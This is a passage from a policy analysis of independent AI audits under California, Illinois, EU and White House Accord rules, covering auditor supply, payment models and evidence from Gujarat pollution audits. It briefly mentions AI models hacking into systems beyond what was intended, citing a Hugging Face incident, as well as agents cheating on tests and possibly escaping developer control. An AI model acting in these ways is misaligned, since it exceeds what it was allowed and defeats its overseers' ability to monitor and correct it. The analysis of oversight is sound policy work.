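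### California: rules for auditors

California's two laws regulate the people who do the testing. Under AB 1405, the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, and bans relationships that would impair their independence. An earlier version would have barred them from working for a company within 12 months before or after auditing it.

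SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, concerns a more select group called independent verification organisations. They must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable methods. The state must act by January 2028 on how it will select and regulate them. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary.

Developers have less reason to volunteer than they would have had under an early version of SB 813. Under that version, courts hearing lawsuits over harm would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). This protection would also have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final law avoids that problem, but leaves the new organisations without guaranteed customers.

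The first Illinois audits will be due about a year before California's auditor registry has to exist. Once it does, an auditor who examines a Californian company to meet Illinois's requirement may also need to register in California, depending on how California interprets "covered AI audit".

### The EU: official testing with limited staff

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The strictest rules generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce serious risks. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists cyberattacks and loss of control, both central to testing agents, among the risks to assess.

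If a developer's documents don't show whether it complies, the Commission can itself test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeated violation.

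These powers are weaker for internal use, because the Act mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market. A company could use a new agent in its own research for months before offering it in Europe.

The Commission's AI Office has to do this work with limited staff and many other duties. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff. That figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it does not show how many people can test a model. The Commission also offered about €9 million in contracts that year for outside help with AI safety, on subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and an interface for evaluating agents. This amount is about an eighth of what the UK's AI Security Institute plans to spend in a year. The Office can probably investigate a few cases in depth, but it would struggle to test every leading model regularly.

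### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

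The outside assessor checks whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Among other things, the controls should prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which is what happened at Hugging Face. The requirement applies during training as well as after release.

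The Accord lets each company choose its auditor and does not appoint a common one or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The quoted text does not require companies to publish the findings. If an auditor reported that a company's monitoring had failed, the board committee would have to ensure it was fixed, but outsiders might never learn of the failure.

A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires audits at least about as strict as the state's. The Accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and has no detailed standard. The administration discussed rules for advanced models with developers in August but has kept them private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The federal Super Intelligence Force is due to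 report in early February 2027 on the risks and opportunities of AI.

Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that some were increasingly doing so. Congress or a court could still change the Illinois requirement before 2028.

### Whether there are enough auditors

There is no official count of the organisations that can test leading agents. The outside groups in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes in autumn 2026 were METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce and Goodfire. Some specialise in one subject, and even METR, which covers the widest range of risks from agents, lists only 25 technical staff. Security companies such as Irregular have relevant skills, but Irregular also runs test environments for developers, so it could end up auditing its own work.

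Apollo's agreement with OpenAI involved six people for four months, or two person-years, which gives a rough idea of the effort an audit takes. If ten companies came under the Illinois law and each needed an audit of that size, the audits would take 20 person-years every year, equivalent to 80% of METR's listed technical staff working full time. Mondaq cites a forecast that the number of models above the law's computing threshold will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Audits are per company, so the number of audits would grow more slowly than the number of models, but each auditor would have more models to examine.

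Legislators can create demand for audits by setting a deadline, but they can't ensure that there will be enough experienced auditors by then. Companies that need a signed report in 2028 will hire whoever meets the legal requirements. In Illinois, an auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm could meet the second condition by hiring a few evaluators from METR or Apollo. That would increase the number of audit firms but not the number of people who can recognise cheating in an agent's logs.

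The shortage is less serious for some parts of the audit. An accountant can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved the results and whether anyone followed up on alerts. But an experienced evaluator is needed to judge whether the tests brought out a model's full ability. A team with both could therefore do a useful Illinois audit with fewer specialists than a full risk assessment needs.

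In the longer run, steady demand should increase the supply of auditors. Firms can train people when they expect work every year, and they would not depend on grants that might end. Illinois gave about 18 months' notice, which is enough time to recruit and train some staff but probably not to build a profession with its own standards.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice normally need outside evaluators, but they are exempt if they search early and still can't find qualified ones. This exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, though it also gives companies less reason to help new evaluators get started.

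The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, is working on common rules. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators can cite these conditions when a developer offers poor terms, but the Forum cannot compel developers to accept them. The standard also does not increase the number of trained staff.

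### Four ways to pay for audits

At the $592,000 a year per person assumed earlier, two person-years cost about $1.2 million. Computing would add to this. The three investigators of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of computing, so $1.6 million is a reasonable guess for a thorough audit. Ten such audits a year would cost about $16 million, roughly the whole 2026 budget of the US government's testing center. At $1.6 million, an audit would also cost more than the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation, so a company that cared only about money might skip its first audit. It would still face bad publicity, and possibly further penalties for failing to publish the report.

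| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main incentive for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Keep the client |
| Developers, through a levy | Public body | Satisfy the public body |
| Taxpayers | Government, using its own staff | Serve officials' priorities and keep the budget |
| Donors | Evaluator, with the developer's consent | Produce work that donors value |

When developers hire their own auditors, they can agree terms quickly and choose one that understands their systems. But an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed. Suppose it makes a profit of $300,000 a year on a client it hopes to keep for ten years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, the report costs the auditor $1.5 million in expected profit. A reputation for honesty also has value, but mainly if investors,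 customers or regulators can tell good audits from bad ones.

If a levy pays for audits, an auditor's income doesn't depend on satisfying the developer. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and it could fund audits similarly. The public body that assigned the auditors would need enough expertise to recognise good work. If it chose the cheapest bid, auditors would have a reason to do less thorough work, and if it always chose the same firm, that firm might stop improving.

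Direct testing by the state removes the need for a private auditor. It works best where testers need classified information or legal powers. But an elected government can cut the testers' budget or stop them from publishing, as happened to the US center in 2026. A state that wants its own AI companies to succeed may also be reluctant to criticise them.

Donors can pay for work that neither companies nor governments want, such as METR's early research on time horizons, but they can't easily guarantee an audit of every developer every year. METR cut back on routine tests in 2026, partly to do larger projects. That was probably a sensible use of its staff, but an auditor doing legally required audits could not make that choice. Donors may also lose interest or have investments in AI.

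For a yearly legal requirement, a levy with publicly assigned auditors looks like the best of the four options. Developers would pay for the audits, as they do under the Illinois law, but would not choose their auditors. Government and donors would still need to fund research into new tests, because an auditor paid a fixed fee has little reason to invent any.

### Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat

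The best evidence on auditor payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

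Under the new system, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing its own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then visited some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the most polluting plants.

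The trial tested the changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of random assignment, but it shows that an auditor's honesty can depend heavily on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work. AI auditors who depend on developers for repeat business have a similar incentive to please them. The Illinois ban on fees tied to results would not remove that incentive, because in Gujarat the main problem was that plants could choose their auditors.

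The effect would probably not be the same size for AI audits. A technician can repeat a measurement of smoke and compare it with a legal limit, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an agent could escape its developer's control. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. With ten AI developers and five auditors, random assignment would often send a developer the same auditor again, or one without the right expertise. Today's AI evaluators may also be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, since METR has published unwelcome findings about companies whose permission it needs.

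Repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a test or reread the same logs at a fraction of the cost of a new audit. If an audit report contains 40 separate findings, 4 of which are too favourable, and the second evaluator rechecks 10 at random, the chance of including at least one of the 4 is about 70%. None of the four sets of rules clearly requires such checks, though the Commission could use its testing powers for them.

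### Objections to mandatory audits

According to Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing that AB 1405 was premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. She warned that a registry would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". Customers may take registration as proof of skill when it mostly shows that an auditor has supplied information and paid a fee. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, supported the bill at the same hearing. He said that businesses could not work without audited accounts, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. Standards might also develop faster once auditors have regular work, and California has until 2029 to write some.

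Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that Illinois covers. A $1.6 million audit would take about 0.3% of revenue at a company on the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share at the largest developers. Companies below the threshold would not have to pay for one. The time the developer's own engineers spend answering questions and preparing records may be a greater burden than the fee.

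Illinois audits happen once a year and companies don't have to pass one before a launch, so the audits shouldn't delay releases. But their findings can quickly become outdated, because at the recent rate agents' time horizons would grow eightfold between two audits. An annual audit is therefore better suited to checking whether a company has reliable procedures than to certifying that its latest agent is safe.

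Critics also fear that companies will produce the required documents without becoming safer. Gujarat shows that this can happen on a large scale. Illinois offers some protection by requiring auditors to describe their methods and examine internal controls, but the developer still chooses the auditor and writes the framework the auditor checks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. Legally it is, but an auditor who only read documents would still rely heavily on what the developer wrote.

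Leaks are a danger because an auditor may see unreleased models, security flaws and trade secrets. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, and having several auditors work for several developers would give attackers more targets. Illinois lets developers keep sensitive documents on their own premises, which reduces the risk but slows the auditor's work. Auditors could also leave the evidence with the developer and take away only their conclusions. A regulator would then need the right to inspect that evidence, but the Illinois law guarantees the state access only to the redacted report.
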